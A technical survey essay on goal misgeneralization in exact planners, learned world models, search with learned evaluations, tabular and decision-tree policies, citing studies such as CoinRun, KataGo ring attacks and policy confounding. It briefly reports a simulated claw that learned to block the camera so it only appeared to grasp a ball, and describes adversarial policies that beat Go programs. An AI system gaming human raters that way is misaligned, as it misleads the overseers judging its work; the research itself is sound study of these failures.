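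In the corridor with the cheese in cell 0, there is no such target. If the weight on cheese could be anything from 0 to 1, going left and going right both have a worst-case value of zero, so a planner that considers only the worst case gains nothing by moving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer further questions to be important in such cases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep every candidate that fits the training data and defer to a person when the candidates conflict, but they warn that requiring all of them to agree may make the system too cautious.

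Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested rewards learned from data. The robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of the name of its terrain. A linear regression on 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target predicted the reward from these numbers. Lava was not among the examples, so its predicted reward was arbitrary. Planning for the worst case still kept the robot away from lava, much as in the simpler versions of the task.

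Both inverse reward design and literal planning did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. Literal planning did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference became harder. It assumed demonstrations based on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so it had to find weights that matched this behaviour as well as work out how uncertain those weights were.

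### Misgeneralization or misspecification?

A wrong learned reward could count as either misspecification or goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' test uses the agent's score on the reward function as written. If (1, −5, 2) counts as the written reward, the flight-booking assistant gets the highest possible score and the failure is misspecification. But nobody wrote those weights; the designers specified only that the assistant should predict Alice's choices correctly. Shah and colleagues treat the learned weights as part of the system that this specification produced, and they classify the failure as goal misgeneralization because Alice's choices were accurate evidence of what she wanted.

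A learned reward can also be misspecified. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and people rated this highly. Because the feedback itself was wrong, more examples with the same camera would have repeated the error, whereas another accurate choice by Alice could have corrected the assistant.

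A reward that a designer tunes by hand is the hardest case to classify. An engineer who receives only the finished reward would call it misspecified. But if we treat the designer and planner as one system, the designer may have judged every test run correctly and still kept a reward that fails in other layouts. "Misgeneralization" is then the more useful description, because the remedy is to test more varied layouts. If the designer misunderstood how rewards add up, "misspecification" fits better.

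### Goals written by language models

People who can't write formal goals can now describe what they want in ordinary language and have a language model translate it, usually into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file contains the rules for actions, and a problem file contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. The goal then comes from a neural network, even if the planner is exact and the rules are correct.

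Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of their company. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the domain provided, and the correct response to those was to explain why. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time, but in 2 to 4 of the 45 impossible cases they wrote a formal goal anyway. These errors are worrying because an exact planner may then carry out a goal that nobody asked for, without any sign of an error.

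Many translation errors are easier to notice because they prevent the planner from finding any plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a delivery problem has the right package, truck and destination but omits the connection between two places. This causes a capability failure rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Such errors can be very common in harder formats. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports that models produced correct plans for only 0.1% of tasks when they directly wrote a version of PDDL with time and numbers, but for 79.3% when they first wrote out the task's structure in a simpler form.

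In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a planner can solve but that describe the wrong task. They accepted a translation into PDDL only if it passed several automatic checks, a planner solved it, and a language model judged it faithful to the original description. In one test with GPT-5.5, all 59 translations passed, but 4 were not equivalent to the reference problem. Claude Opus 4.7 made no such errors on the same test.

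On problems with time and numbers, the two models' translations passed the checks 93% to 100% of the time but matched the reference only 7% to 25% of the time. That gap overstates how many translations described the wrong task, because the comparison required an exact match apart from object names, and the same task can have more than one correct description. In the test where all of Opus 4.7's translations were equivalent to the reference, only 77% matched it exactly.

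These error rates show how often a planner might receive a wrong goal, but not how often goal misgeneralization is the cause. A model may have learned a proxy for what users want, or it may have misread an ambiguous sentence. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to check whether the errors follow a consistent pattern that also fits the training data.

Asking the model to correct rejected translations doesn't always help. When Rosa and colleagues did this with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini in three domains, the share of translations that passed the checks rose from 40% to 42%, but the share that exactly matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%. The model judging faithfulness was also unreliable. Of 24 translations reviewed by hand, it had accepted 12, and 3 of those described the wrong task.

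## Search with a learned world model or a learned evaluation

Goal misgeneralization can also arise when a planner has to learn its world model, including what produces reward. It can arise even in a planner that knows the true rules and reward, if the planner stops its search early and uses a learned estimate of what would come next.

### Planning with an uncertain model

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, which gives each possible model a probability, and updates these probabilities as data come in. It then chooses the plan with the highest average value across the models. If two models predict the training data equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds between them remain the same as in the prior.

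Suppose a planner in the five-cell corridor knows how to move but not what produces the reward. It considers two models, one in which entering the cell with the cheese gives a reward of 1 and another in which entering cell 4 does. The planner trains in a thousand corridors with the cheese in cell 4, where both models predict every reward correctly. If it gave the cheese model a probability of 0.4 before training, it still does afterward.

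Now the cheese is in cell 0 and the planner is in cell 2. Going left is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average, and going right is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The planner goes right and earns 0. It made no approximations, and its calculation was the best possible given its prior.

The mistake would lose less reward if the episode continued after the planner reached either end of the corridor. The planner would find no reward in cell 4, infer that the reward is at the cheese, and walk back to cell 0. It would get the reward at step 6, discounted to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, instead of the 0.9 it would get by going left at once.

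### Hidden rules in a visible world

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in general terms. An agent may see the full state of a new situation and still not know which rules apply there, because its training didn't settle the question. Since part of the situation is in effect hidden, the paper models this as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state.

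In their version, the *epistemic POMDP*, each episode begins by sampling one model from those that fit the training data, weighted by their probabilities. The agent acts in that model without knowing which one it is. The models can differ in their rewards as well as their transition rules, so the corridor is an example. Ghosh and colleagues show that if the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in the real environment equals its return in this POMDP, so the best policy for the POMDP is also the best for generalizing.

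That policy can look suboptimal in training. In one of their examples, a robotic zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. With enough practice it can read every training map perfectly, so reading the map is optimal in training. But if it would misread more than 5% of new maps, it should look through the windows.

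Ghosh and colleagues also tested agents that had to keep guessing the label of a picture of clothing until they got it right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN, a standard learning method, repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely on some new pictures. Two variants that changed their guesses after a mistake did as well in training and better on new pictures. For example, if a picture has a 0.8 probability of being a shirt and a 0.2 probability of being a coat, an agent that switches after a mistake makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average, while one that always says "shirt" never finishes in one case out of five.

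This is excellent advice for an agent that can notice its mistakes in time, but it doesn't supply the prior. If the reward depended on the right-hand end in 60% of environments like the corridor, going right would be the better choice. The planner fails because its prior favours a model that happens to be false, and no training corridor contradicted that model.

### Bad priors for an ideal agent

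A broader prior may not solve the problem. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has the broadest prior in the literature. It considers every computable environment and plans optimally across all of them. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent could achieve with unlimited computation.

AIXI's prior usually gives more weight to environments that short programs can describe, and a program's length depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

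Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as "always go right". The construction works as follows:

1. Take an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent goes right, but pays 0 forever after any other move.
2. Choose a prior that gives this environment a probability of about 99% and spreads the rest over all the computable environments.
3. While the agent goes right, the trap environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of environments. Its probability therefore stays at about 99%, whatever the agent observes.
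4. With values scaled from 0 to 1, any other move is worth at most about 0.01, because it pays only in the remaining 1% of cases.

AIXI therefore keeps going right unless it expects less than about 0.01 from doing so. It never collects the evidence that would correct it, because that would require a move it expects to be ruinous. Leike and Hutter prove the same for any computable policy.

They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifespan. Under this prior, the agent's observations during its life don't depend on its actions, so every policy looks equally good and the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

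Leike and Hutter built these priors to cause trouble, and a sensible designer would not choose them, but nobody has found a natural choice of language that rules out bad priors. A common remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. This helps an agent that gets many attempts, but in the original corridor, entering either end finishes the episode, so exploring the wrong end still earns 0.

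### "Known" does more work than "exact"

The planners in these examples are exact, so exactness alone offers little protection against goal misgeneralization. An inexact planner with the true model might choose any policy whose value in the current corridor is within 0.01 of the best. From cell 2, any policy that goes to the wrong end is worth 0.9 less than the best, so this planner always reaches the cheese. More computation would remove its small error, but the Bayesian planner would still move right however much computation it used.

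A known world model therefore matters more than exact planning for ruling out goal misgeneralization. An approximation is fairly harmless if its error is small in the situation the planner faces. Learned approximations are riskier because a small error on the training data doesn't guarantee a small error elsewhere.

How a planner fails also depends on what it doesn't know. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of the environment's dynamics, and its goals to its understanding of the reward. A planner that is wrong about the effects of its actions will usually act ineffectively, which is a capability failure, while one that is wrong about what produces reward will usually pursue the wrong goal efficiently.

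The correspondence is only rough. Suppose there is cheese at the left end of a corridor and a crumb at the right end, and the planner's model wrongly contains a wall blocking the way to the cheese. The planner goes to the crumb, and an observer might conclude that it prefers crumbs. In fact, the planner assigns the cheese the correct value, but its model contains no path to it.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

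Learned world models still make many errors about dynamics. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) trained models on recordings of experts doing one task, then used the models to plan for another. The physics stayed the same, and the individual positions and actions in the new tasks fell within the range of the training data, but their combinations were unusual.

In one training task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In the new task, Avoid-T, it only has to move around the block. The table gives the share of attempts in which planning reached the goal. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM received images, while three other models received the true positions of the objects.

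| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Three models given true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 85% | 74% | 89–93% |
| Avoid-T (new task) | 27% | 11% | 99–100% |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 27% | 35% | 71–74% |
| Extract-Peg (new task) | 6% | 11% | 17–25% |

On Avoid-T, the models with true positions did better than on their training task, so interpreting images accounted for much of the other two models' difficulty. Sensorimotor World Model, another image-based model, did equally well on both tasks. On Extract-Peg, even the models with true positions mostly failed. Nam and colleagues repeatedly found that movement through free space often transferred to new tasks, but precise contact between objects did not.

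Nam and colleagues trace part of the problem to how experts behave. When an expert in Push-T is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. A model can predict these recordings well by learning where the expert goes next and ignoring the action it is given. To test this, they kept the state the same, varied the action, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the experts' goal strongly constrained what they did.

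This is another case of underspecification. A model that uses the action and one that ignores it can make the same predictions on the recordings but different ones when someone tries a different action. But the result is mostly a capability failure, because Nam and colleagues gave the planner the correct goal for each task. If a model predicts movement towards the block whatever the action, the planner can't tell good actions from bad ones, but it doesn't acquire the goal of pushing the block.

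Nam and colleagues' planner was also approximate. It tried 300 sequences of actions at a time and refined the best ones over 30 rounds. Some failures may therefore be due to the planner, although its near-perfect scores on Avoid-T suggest it could handle that task when the model was good enough.

### Plans that pass through impossible states

Some planners break a task into stages by having a learned model propose states to aim for. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied what happens when the agent can't reach a proposed state. Their test game has a monster that the agent can defeat only with both a sword and a shield. The agent can't drop either item, so once it holds both, it can never return to a state in which it holds neither. A learned model may still propose such a state, or one that could never exist, such as a picture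 of the game with no agent in it.

The planner values a target by adding the reward on the way there to the value of continuing from it. If the agent can't reach the target, the planner is counting value from a future that can't happen, and it may prefer an impossible route to a possible one. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that most agents of this kind blindly trust the targets their models generate.

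These errors are hard to classify from behaviour alone. An agent that heads for an impossible state can look as if it has a different goal, but the cause is a mistake about what it can reach. To address that mistake, Zhao and colleagues train a second component to estimate how many steps each target would take, and the estimate for an impossible target rises towards infinity. The agent then rejects targets that it probably can't reach. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the misguided behaviour and improved performance.

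### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known planner with a learned model. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and a policy together, as *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains, and doesn't try to reproduce the whole environment. MuZero can therefore be wrong about what produces reward as well as about dynamics.

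*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model was generally inaccurate at evaluating policies unlike the one that had collected its data. The learned policy partly offset this weakness by keeping the search in areas where the model was more accurate. This works well in familiar situations, but it means the search can't be relied on to correct the learned policy.

### Cutting the search short

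A planner may know the true rules and reward but lack the time to search to the end. It usually searches only a few steps ahead, then uses an evaluation to estimate the value of each state where the search stopped.

Suppose the planner looks one step ahead and its evaluation is wrong by at most e in any state. The next state's value counts only γ times as much as an immediate reward, so the total for each action is wrong by at most γe. The best action may look γe too bad and another action γe too good, so the planner may choose an action that is up to 2γe worse than the best. It can make the same mistake at every later step, with discounting, which adds up to

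loss ≤ 2γe + γ(2γe) + γ²(2γe) + … = 2γe / (1 − γ)

If the planner instead looks n steps ahead before each move, the evaluation counts only γⁿ times as much:

loss ≤ 2γⁿe / (1 − γ)

Deeper search therefore reduces the possible damage, but slowly when γ is close to 1. Halving the bound takes about 7 extra steps of depth when γ is 0.9 and about 693 when it is 0.999. With γ at 0.999, an error of only 0.01 gives a bound of about 20 for a one-step search. This is more than the coin in CoinRun is worth, which is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing in that game.

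The bound is also hard to use with a learned evaluation because it depends on the largest error, including errors in situations that training never covered. For example, a longer corridor has 21 cells, numbered 0 to 20, and the cheese is always in cell 20 during training. One evaluation fits the training data perfectly but depends only on the agent's position, giving cell 19 a value of 1, cell 18 a value of 0.9, and so on down to cell 1.

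Now the cheese is in cell 0 and the agent is in cell 10. The planner has the true rules and the true reward, and γ is 0.9. If it searches fewer than 10 steps ahead, it doesn't find the cheese, so it follows the evaluation and goes right. With a one-step search, it walks to cell 19 and finds that entering cell 20 gives no reward. It steps back to cell 18, then returns to cell 19 because that cell has a higher value, and keeps moving between the two indefinitely. If it searches 10 or more steps ahead, it finds the cheese and goes left.

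The shallow planner competently travels toward the place where the cheese used to be, because its evaluation matched the true values only in training. This is goal misgeneralization, even though the rules and the reward are correct. The search does stop the agent from completing the old journey, whereas an agent with a fixed policy of "go right" would complete it.

The largest error in this evaluation is about 0.85, so the bound is about 15 for a one-step search and doesn't fall below 1 until the search is 27 steps deep. From cell 10, a depth of 10 is enough, because the bound is for the worst possible arrangement of errors and most real arrangements do less harm.

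### The CoinRun critic

The CoinRun critic is a learned evaluation of this kind. It gave high values near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues tested it on 950 images from different stages of the levels and analysed which parts of an image raised its estimates. In their analysis, the end wall was at least as prominent as the coin.

The agent did not seek the states where the critic's estimates were highest, even though training uses those estimates to improve the policy. In a typical level with a passable end wall, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. The agent then walked through the wall, as it always did.

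These agents didn't search. A planner that used the same critic to evaluate the ends of a short search would probably stay near the wall instead of running through it, and it would collect a coin only if the search reached one. The same training run could therefore produce different wrong goals, depending on whether a designer used the learned policy or the learned critic. Langosco and colleagues add that a policy could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the true values.

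### Can a value function be a goal?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like the human brain, describes agents in which one part proposes plans, a world model predicts their results, and a learned value function scores them. The agent chooses plans using the value function rather than the reward itself, which arrives later and adjusts the value function. If the value function ranks plans differently than the reward would, a better planner will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. Byrnes regards this as the most obvious way for such an agent to become dangerous.

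One objection is that a value function and a reward function are different kinds of things, so a difference between them isn't a fault. If the reward is for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. The correct value function solves the Bellman equation for the given reward and world model. Byrnes accepted this correction, but it doesn't address his main worry, which is that a learned value function may fail to solve the equation in new situations.

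Another objection is that the value function in such an agent may be too simple to direct difficult plans. It might learn to rely on the world model's predictions about which plans will succeed, and those predictions might serve a goal that the world model attributes to the agent. The misleading goal would then be in the world model. Byrnes replies that thoughts about one's own goals get their value from the history of rewards, as any other thoughts do, so the value function still determines whether the agent acts on them.

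The corridor example supports Byrnes's basic point that an evaluation can act as a goal. It also suggests that the evaluation's errors have to point in a consistent direction for this to happen. An evaluation that rises steadily towards the right-hand end steers the agent there from almost anywhere, while scattered errors would only make the agent perform poorly.

### How Go programs lose

The attacks on Go programs show errors of the scattered kind. KataGo is a superhuman program that searches with the true rules of Go, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It trained by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

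The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of the program with defences against such attacks. The table combines results from both papers. A visit is one pass of the search through the tree of possible moves.

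| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | No search | 100% |
| 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no special training | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no special training | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
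| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

More search helps, as the bound would suggest, but not enough to stop the attacker. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The comparison between versions is less direct, because the researchers trained new attackers against the later ones. KataGo's extra training worked well against the old attacker, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version at 32 visits, but much less well against new variations of the same attack.

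Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks still beat the program. They suspect self-play is responsible, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never learn to judge such rings.

KataGo's defeats are best described as capability failures. It had the true rules, and its training rewarded winning. When it loses a ring of stones, it isn't skilfully achieving something else, and no simple alternative goal predicts its moves. It pursues positions that its network rates highly both when it plays well and when it plays badly, so this isn't evidence of a different goal. A learned evaluation can cause either a capability failure or goal misgeneralization, and seeing a planner lose isn't enough to tell which occurred.

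### Evaluations written by hand

A hand-written evaluation can also be wrong. Suppose a programmer tells a robot in a maze to look one step ahead and move to the square with the shortest straight-line distance to the cheese. If a wall blocks the way, the robot may walk into a dead end beside the cheese and stay there. The error comes from the programmer's simplification, not from a learning algorithm that selected it for its score.

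The search algorithm A* would use the same estimate only to decide which routes to examine first. It would still find a shortest route as long as the estimate never exceeded the true distance.

Chess programs are a less clear case. A traditional evaluation counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A program that searches only two moves ahead may capture a queen and allow checkmate on the fourth move, so it appears to pursue pieces rather than wins. The programmer wrote the values by hand, but people arrived at them through long experience of which pieces tend to win games.

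If the programmer adjusts the evaluation's numbers until the program wins a set of practice games, the evaluation becomes a learned component, like a reward tuned by trial and error.

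## Policies learned without neural networks

A system can also learn its policy directly, without a planner, as the CoinRun agent did. Goal misgeneralization can then arise even in a simple table of numbers, but only if the system applies what it learned in one situation to another.

### Two tables in the corridor

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that can learn a policy without a neural network. The program keeps a table with a row for each state. Each row has a number for each action, which estimates the reward that will follow. After every step, the program moves the number for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest number in the next state's row. The finished policy picks the action with the highest number in the current state's row.

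Suppose two agents learn this way in the five-cell corridor, with the cheese always in cell 4 and γ at 0.9. The first agent's table has one row for each cell the agent can stand in. With enough practice, the numbers for going right from cells 1, 2 and 3 reach 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as in value iteration, and the numbers for going left are all lower. The second agent's table has one row for each combination of the agent's cell and the cheese's cell. Its rows for cheese in cell 4 end up with the same numbers, but its rows for cheese in cell 0 keep their starting value of 0 because the agent never visits those states.

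Now the cheese moves to cell 0. The first agent uses the same three rows as before and walks straight to cell 4. The second agent finds two equal numbers in every row, so it picks at random and wanders until it reaches one end or the other. Their average rewards are:

| Starting cell | Best possible | Rows for the agent's cell | Rows for the agent's cell and the cheese's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
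| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.17 |

The first agent competently goes to the wrong place, while the second has a capability failure and earns more. (If the second program broke ties by trying "right" first, its agent would also walk to cell 4. Listing "left" first would then send it to the cheese, but the first agent would still go right.)

Goal misgeneralization therefore requires an agent both to learn from ambiguous data and to reuse in a new situation what it learned in an old one. An agent using the first table has to do this, because the table has only one row for cell 2, whether the cheese is on the right or the left.

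Sharing can also lead to the intended goal. Suppose a third table has a row for each distance from the cheese, and its actions are "towards the cheese" and "away from the cheese". In the same training corridors, this agent learns to go towards the cheese from distances of 1, 2 and 3. When the cheese moves, the agent turns left and gets it.

The first agent arguably never had a chance to learn the intended goal, because its table has no information about the cheese. The CoinRun agent did have the coin on its screen, and a decision tree can likewise be given the cheese's location. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs and then gives an action. Suppose an exact planner labels the three training states with their best actions, and a tree-learning program has to reproduce the labels from the agent's cell and the cheese's cell. A typical program adds a question only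 if it helps separate examples with different labels. All three labels are "right", so the program adds no questions and returns a tree that always goes right.

The intended policy needed only one question, "Is the cheese in cell 0?" The program would have added that question if the examples had included corridors with the cheese in cell 0. An exact planner produced the labels, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a tree that imitates it.

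### What near-optimal training permits

The theorems by Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply to tables and trees as much as to networks, because they cover every possible way of choosing actions in every level. Their definitions sort levels by whether pursuing the proxy goal can do harm:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
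- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best score on the intended goal.

In the corridor, the agent starts in cell 2 and the proxy goal rewards entering cell 4. The level with the cheese in cell 4 is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is in cell 0, pursuing the proxy goal earns 0 instead of 0.9, so that level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

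Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in deployment, and ε the training tolerance, with scores from 0 to 1. As mentioned earlier, the first theorem shows that training may accept a policy with the proxy goal if α is at most ε. It also shows that this policy falls more than βC short on the intended goal in deployment.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal in every level, and in each distinguishing level it does so in a way that costs more than C. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. On the others it can't lose more than 1, because scores stop at 1. Its average loss in training is therefore

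α × (loss on distinguishing levels) + (1 − α) × 0 ≤ α ≤ ε

which is small enough for training to accept it. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, or more than βC on average.

In the corridor, going right from cell 2 loses exactly 0.9 in each distinguishing level, so it loses 0.9α on average. With a tolerance of 0.05, training may accept "go right" as long as α is at most 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%. The theorem guarantees this only for α up to 5%, because it allows for a loss of up to 1.

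| Share of training corridors with cheese in cell 0 | Tolerance | Average loss from going right | May training accept "go right"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.0009 | No |
| 3% | 0.05 | 0.027 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | No |

In the first row, training has no distinguishing levels, so "go right" is exactly optimal and a perfect optimizer with unlimited time could still return it. Perfect optimization helps only if training includes at least one distinguishing level. An exact optimizer of the training score differs from an exact planner with a known world model because it optimizes for the training situations rather than the current one.

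The second theorem concerns a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. Training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that maximizes that regret, instead of averaging over a fixed mixture. Any policy within ε of the best on this objective also scores within ε of the best possible in deployment, for any mixture of the available levels.

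A policy that observes the level can be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. An acceptable policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture, so regret in deployment is also at most ε. In the corridor, "go right" has a worst-case regret of 0.9, so a tolerance of 0.05 rules it out.

The guarantee weakens when the policy can't observe everything. An agent that starts in cell 2 and whose table has rows only for its own cell has a worst-case regret of at least 0.45. It achieves this minimum by choosing its first direction at random and then continuing that way. If the cheese is always in cell 0 during deployment, this agent earns 0.45 on average, although an agent with the same kind of table could earn 0.9 by always going left.

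Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. They note that another approach may be needed if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. Comparing policies by regret also matters, because an adversary that minimized the agent's score could keep choosing mazes with unreachable cheese, where every policy scores 0 and the agent learns nothing about goals.

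### Finding the rare levels

The experiments that accompany the theorems used neural networks, but they show how closely practice follows the theory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on 13 × 13 grids, with walls on about a quarter of the squares. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal also rewards collecting keys for their own sake. The researchers trained agents on mixes containing 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

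In the corner game, standard training needed about 10% of its levels to be distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods were robust at 1%. These methods keep a collection of levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them more often. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner enter the collection and stay there until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

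A method of this kind can only repeat the levels it finds, so when there were no distinguishing levels to find, the main versions failed as standard training did. But one method also makes random changes to levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it move the cheese, it could prevent the failure even though the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

The failure also varied in degree. The researchers tested one trained agent from each set-up in a maze with the same walls and starting square, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents collected the cheese in more of these positions when their training included more distinguishing levels or used a more advanced method.

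### A decision tree that gets stuck

There are few published tests of goal misgeneralization in policies other than neural networks. The closest is in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024). Its method, SYMPOL, uses reinforcement learning to adjust a decision tree directly. With redundant branches removed, the trees averaged about 50 nodes, few enough for a person to read.

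Marton and colleagues trained a decision tree on DistShift, a small grid game in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the game consistently, but when they read the tree, they found that it had essentially learned to keep an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, it learned to recognise the goal and reach it.

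Marton and colleagues present this as a case of goal misgeneralization, which would be good evidence that the failure doesn't require a neural network. Training was certainly underspecified, and randomizing positions fixed that. But getting stuck seems to be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

The comparison of agents and devices makes it hard to argue that the agent was competently pursuing a goal of following the wall until something blocked it. In the gridworld check by Langosco and colleagues, a device could react to its last move and the kind of cell ahead, and "keep an empty square on the left" is nearly that simple. A description of the tree as a device would probably predict its path at least as well as any goal would. The same problem affects simple learners in general, since a policy that is easy to read also has a short description as a device. Such a policy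 counts as an agent only in an environment where a goal such as "reach the corner" predicts its moves much better than a few fixed reactions do.

The experiment also used an ordinary neural network as SYMPOL's critic, because Marton and colleagues wanted only the policy to be readable. The finished tree contains no network, but the critic helped to select it, so someone who believes that networks cause goal misgeneralization could blame the critic.

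According to Marton and colleagues, neural network policies in the same game, which people can't read, behaved the same way as the trees when the goal or the lava moved. That suggests the fixed training levels caused the failure, not something peculiar to trees or networks. But if both kinds of policy had a capability failure, the comparison doesn't show whether both can also learn the wrong goal.

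### Habits that the agent creates

In the cases so far, the proxy goal worked because of how the designer built the levels. An agent can also make the proxy goal hard to distinguish from the intended one by settling into a routine. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

The main example is a maze with two possible goals, one green and one purple. A signal shows the agent which goal is right. The agent sees it only at the start but can remember it. Reaching the right goal gives a reward of 1, reaching the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. Once the agent consistently takes the upper path to green and the lower path to purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can work out the right goal from its location.

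Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that relies on its location will then walk efficiently to the wrong goal. This closely resembles goal misgeneralization, although Suau and colleagues describe it as a failure to generalize to unusual routes through the same environment. Early in training, when the agent still wandered, it was often in situations where location and signal did not match. These situations disappeared as its policy improved, so their share in training depended on the agent's own behaviour.

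The experiments used two learning methods, each with ten random seeds, in this maze and two other small environments. PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, at first improved in both the original and the altered environments, but its score in the altered ones then fell as it committed to one route. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, did well in both for much longer. In the maze with ice, DQN got worse when its memory held only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, but continuing to take a random action 10% of the time prevented this. With PPO, random actions worked in the maze but not in an environment called Key2Door.

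All of these agents were neural networks. Suau and colleagues argue that ordinary tables avoid policy confounding because every state has its own entry, so an agent can't learn to ignore part of the state. The results for the two tables in the corridor are consistent with this, but they also show that a table whose rows leave out part of the state can have the same problem as a network that learns to ignore that part.

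A follow-up paper, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, includes the numbers to check this in Key2Door. The agent has to collect a key at the left end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the right end, which is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. In training, the agent starts near the key. In the test, it starts next to the door without the key. Suau uses value iteration and simulated episodes, not a network, to calculate what happens at the location next to the door:

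| Action next to the door | Value with the key | Value without the key | Average for a table with rows for location only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, to the door | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Left, towards the key | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

These figures are for an agent that moves at random in training. It already has the key on 83.2% of its visits to this location because it started near the key. The last column weights the two values by how often each case occurs. An agent with this table will prefer to go right, and in the test it will go to the door without the key. If the agent instead takes the best action 90% of the time in training, it has the key on 99.9% of its visits, so it almost never arrives without the key, which is the case that could correct the habit.

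Policy confounding requires an agent to treat different states alike, but it doesn't require a neural network. In the experiments, the network learned which differences to ignore, whereas with the table, a person chooses them in advance.

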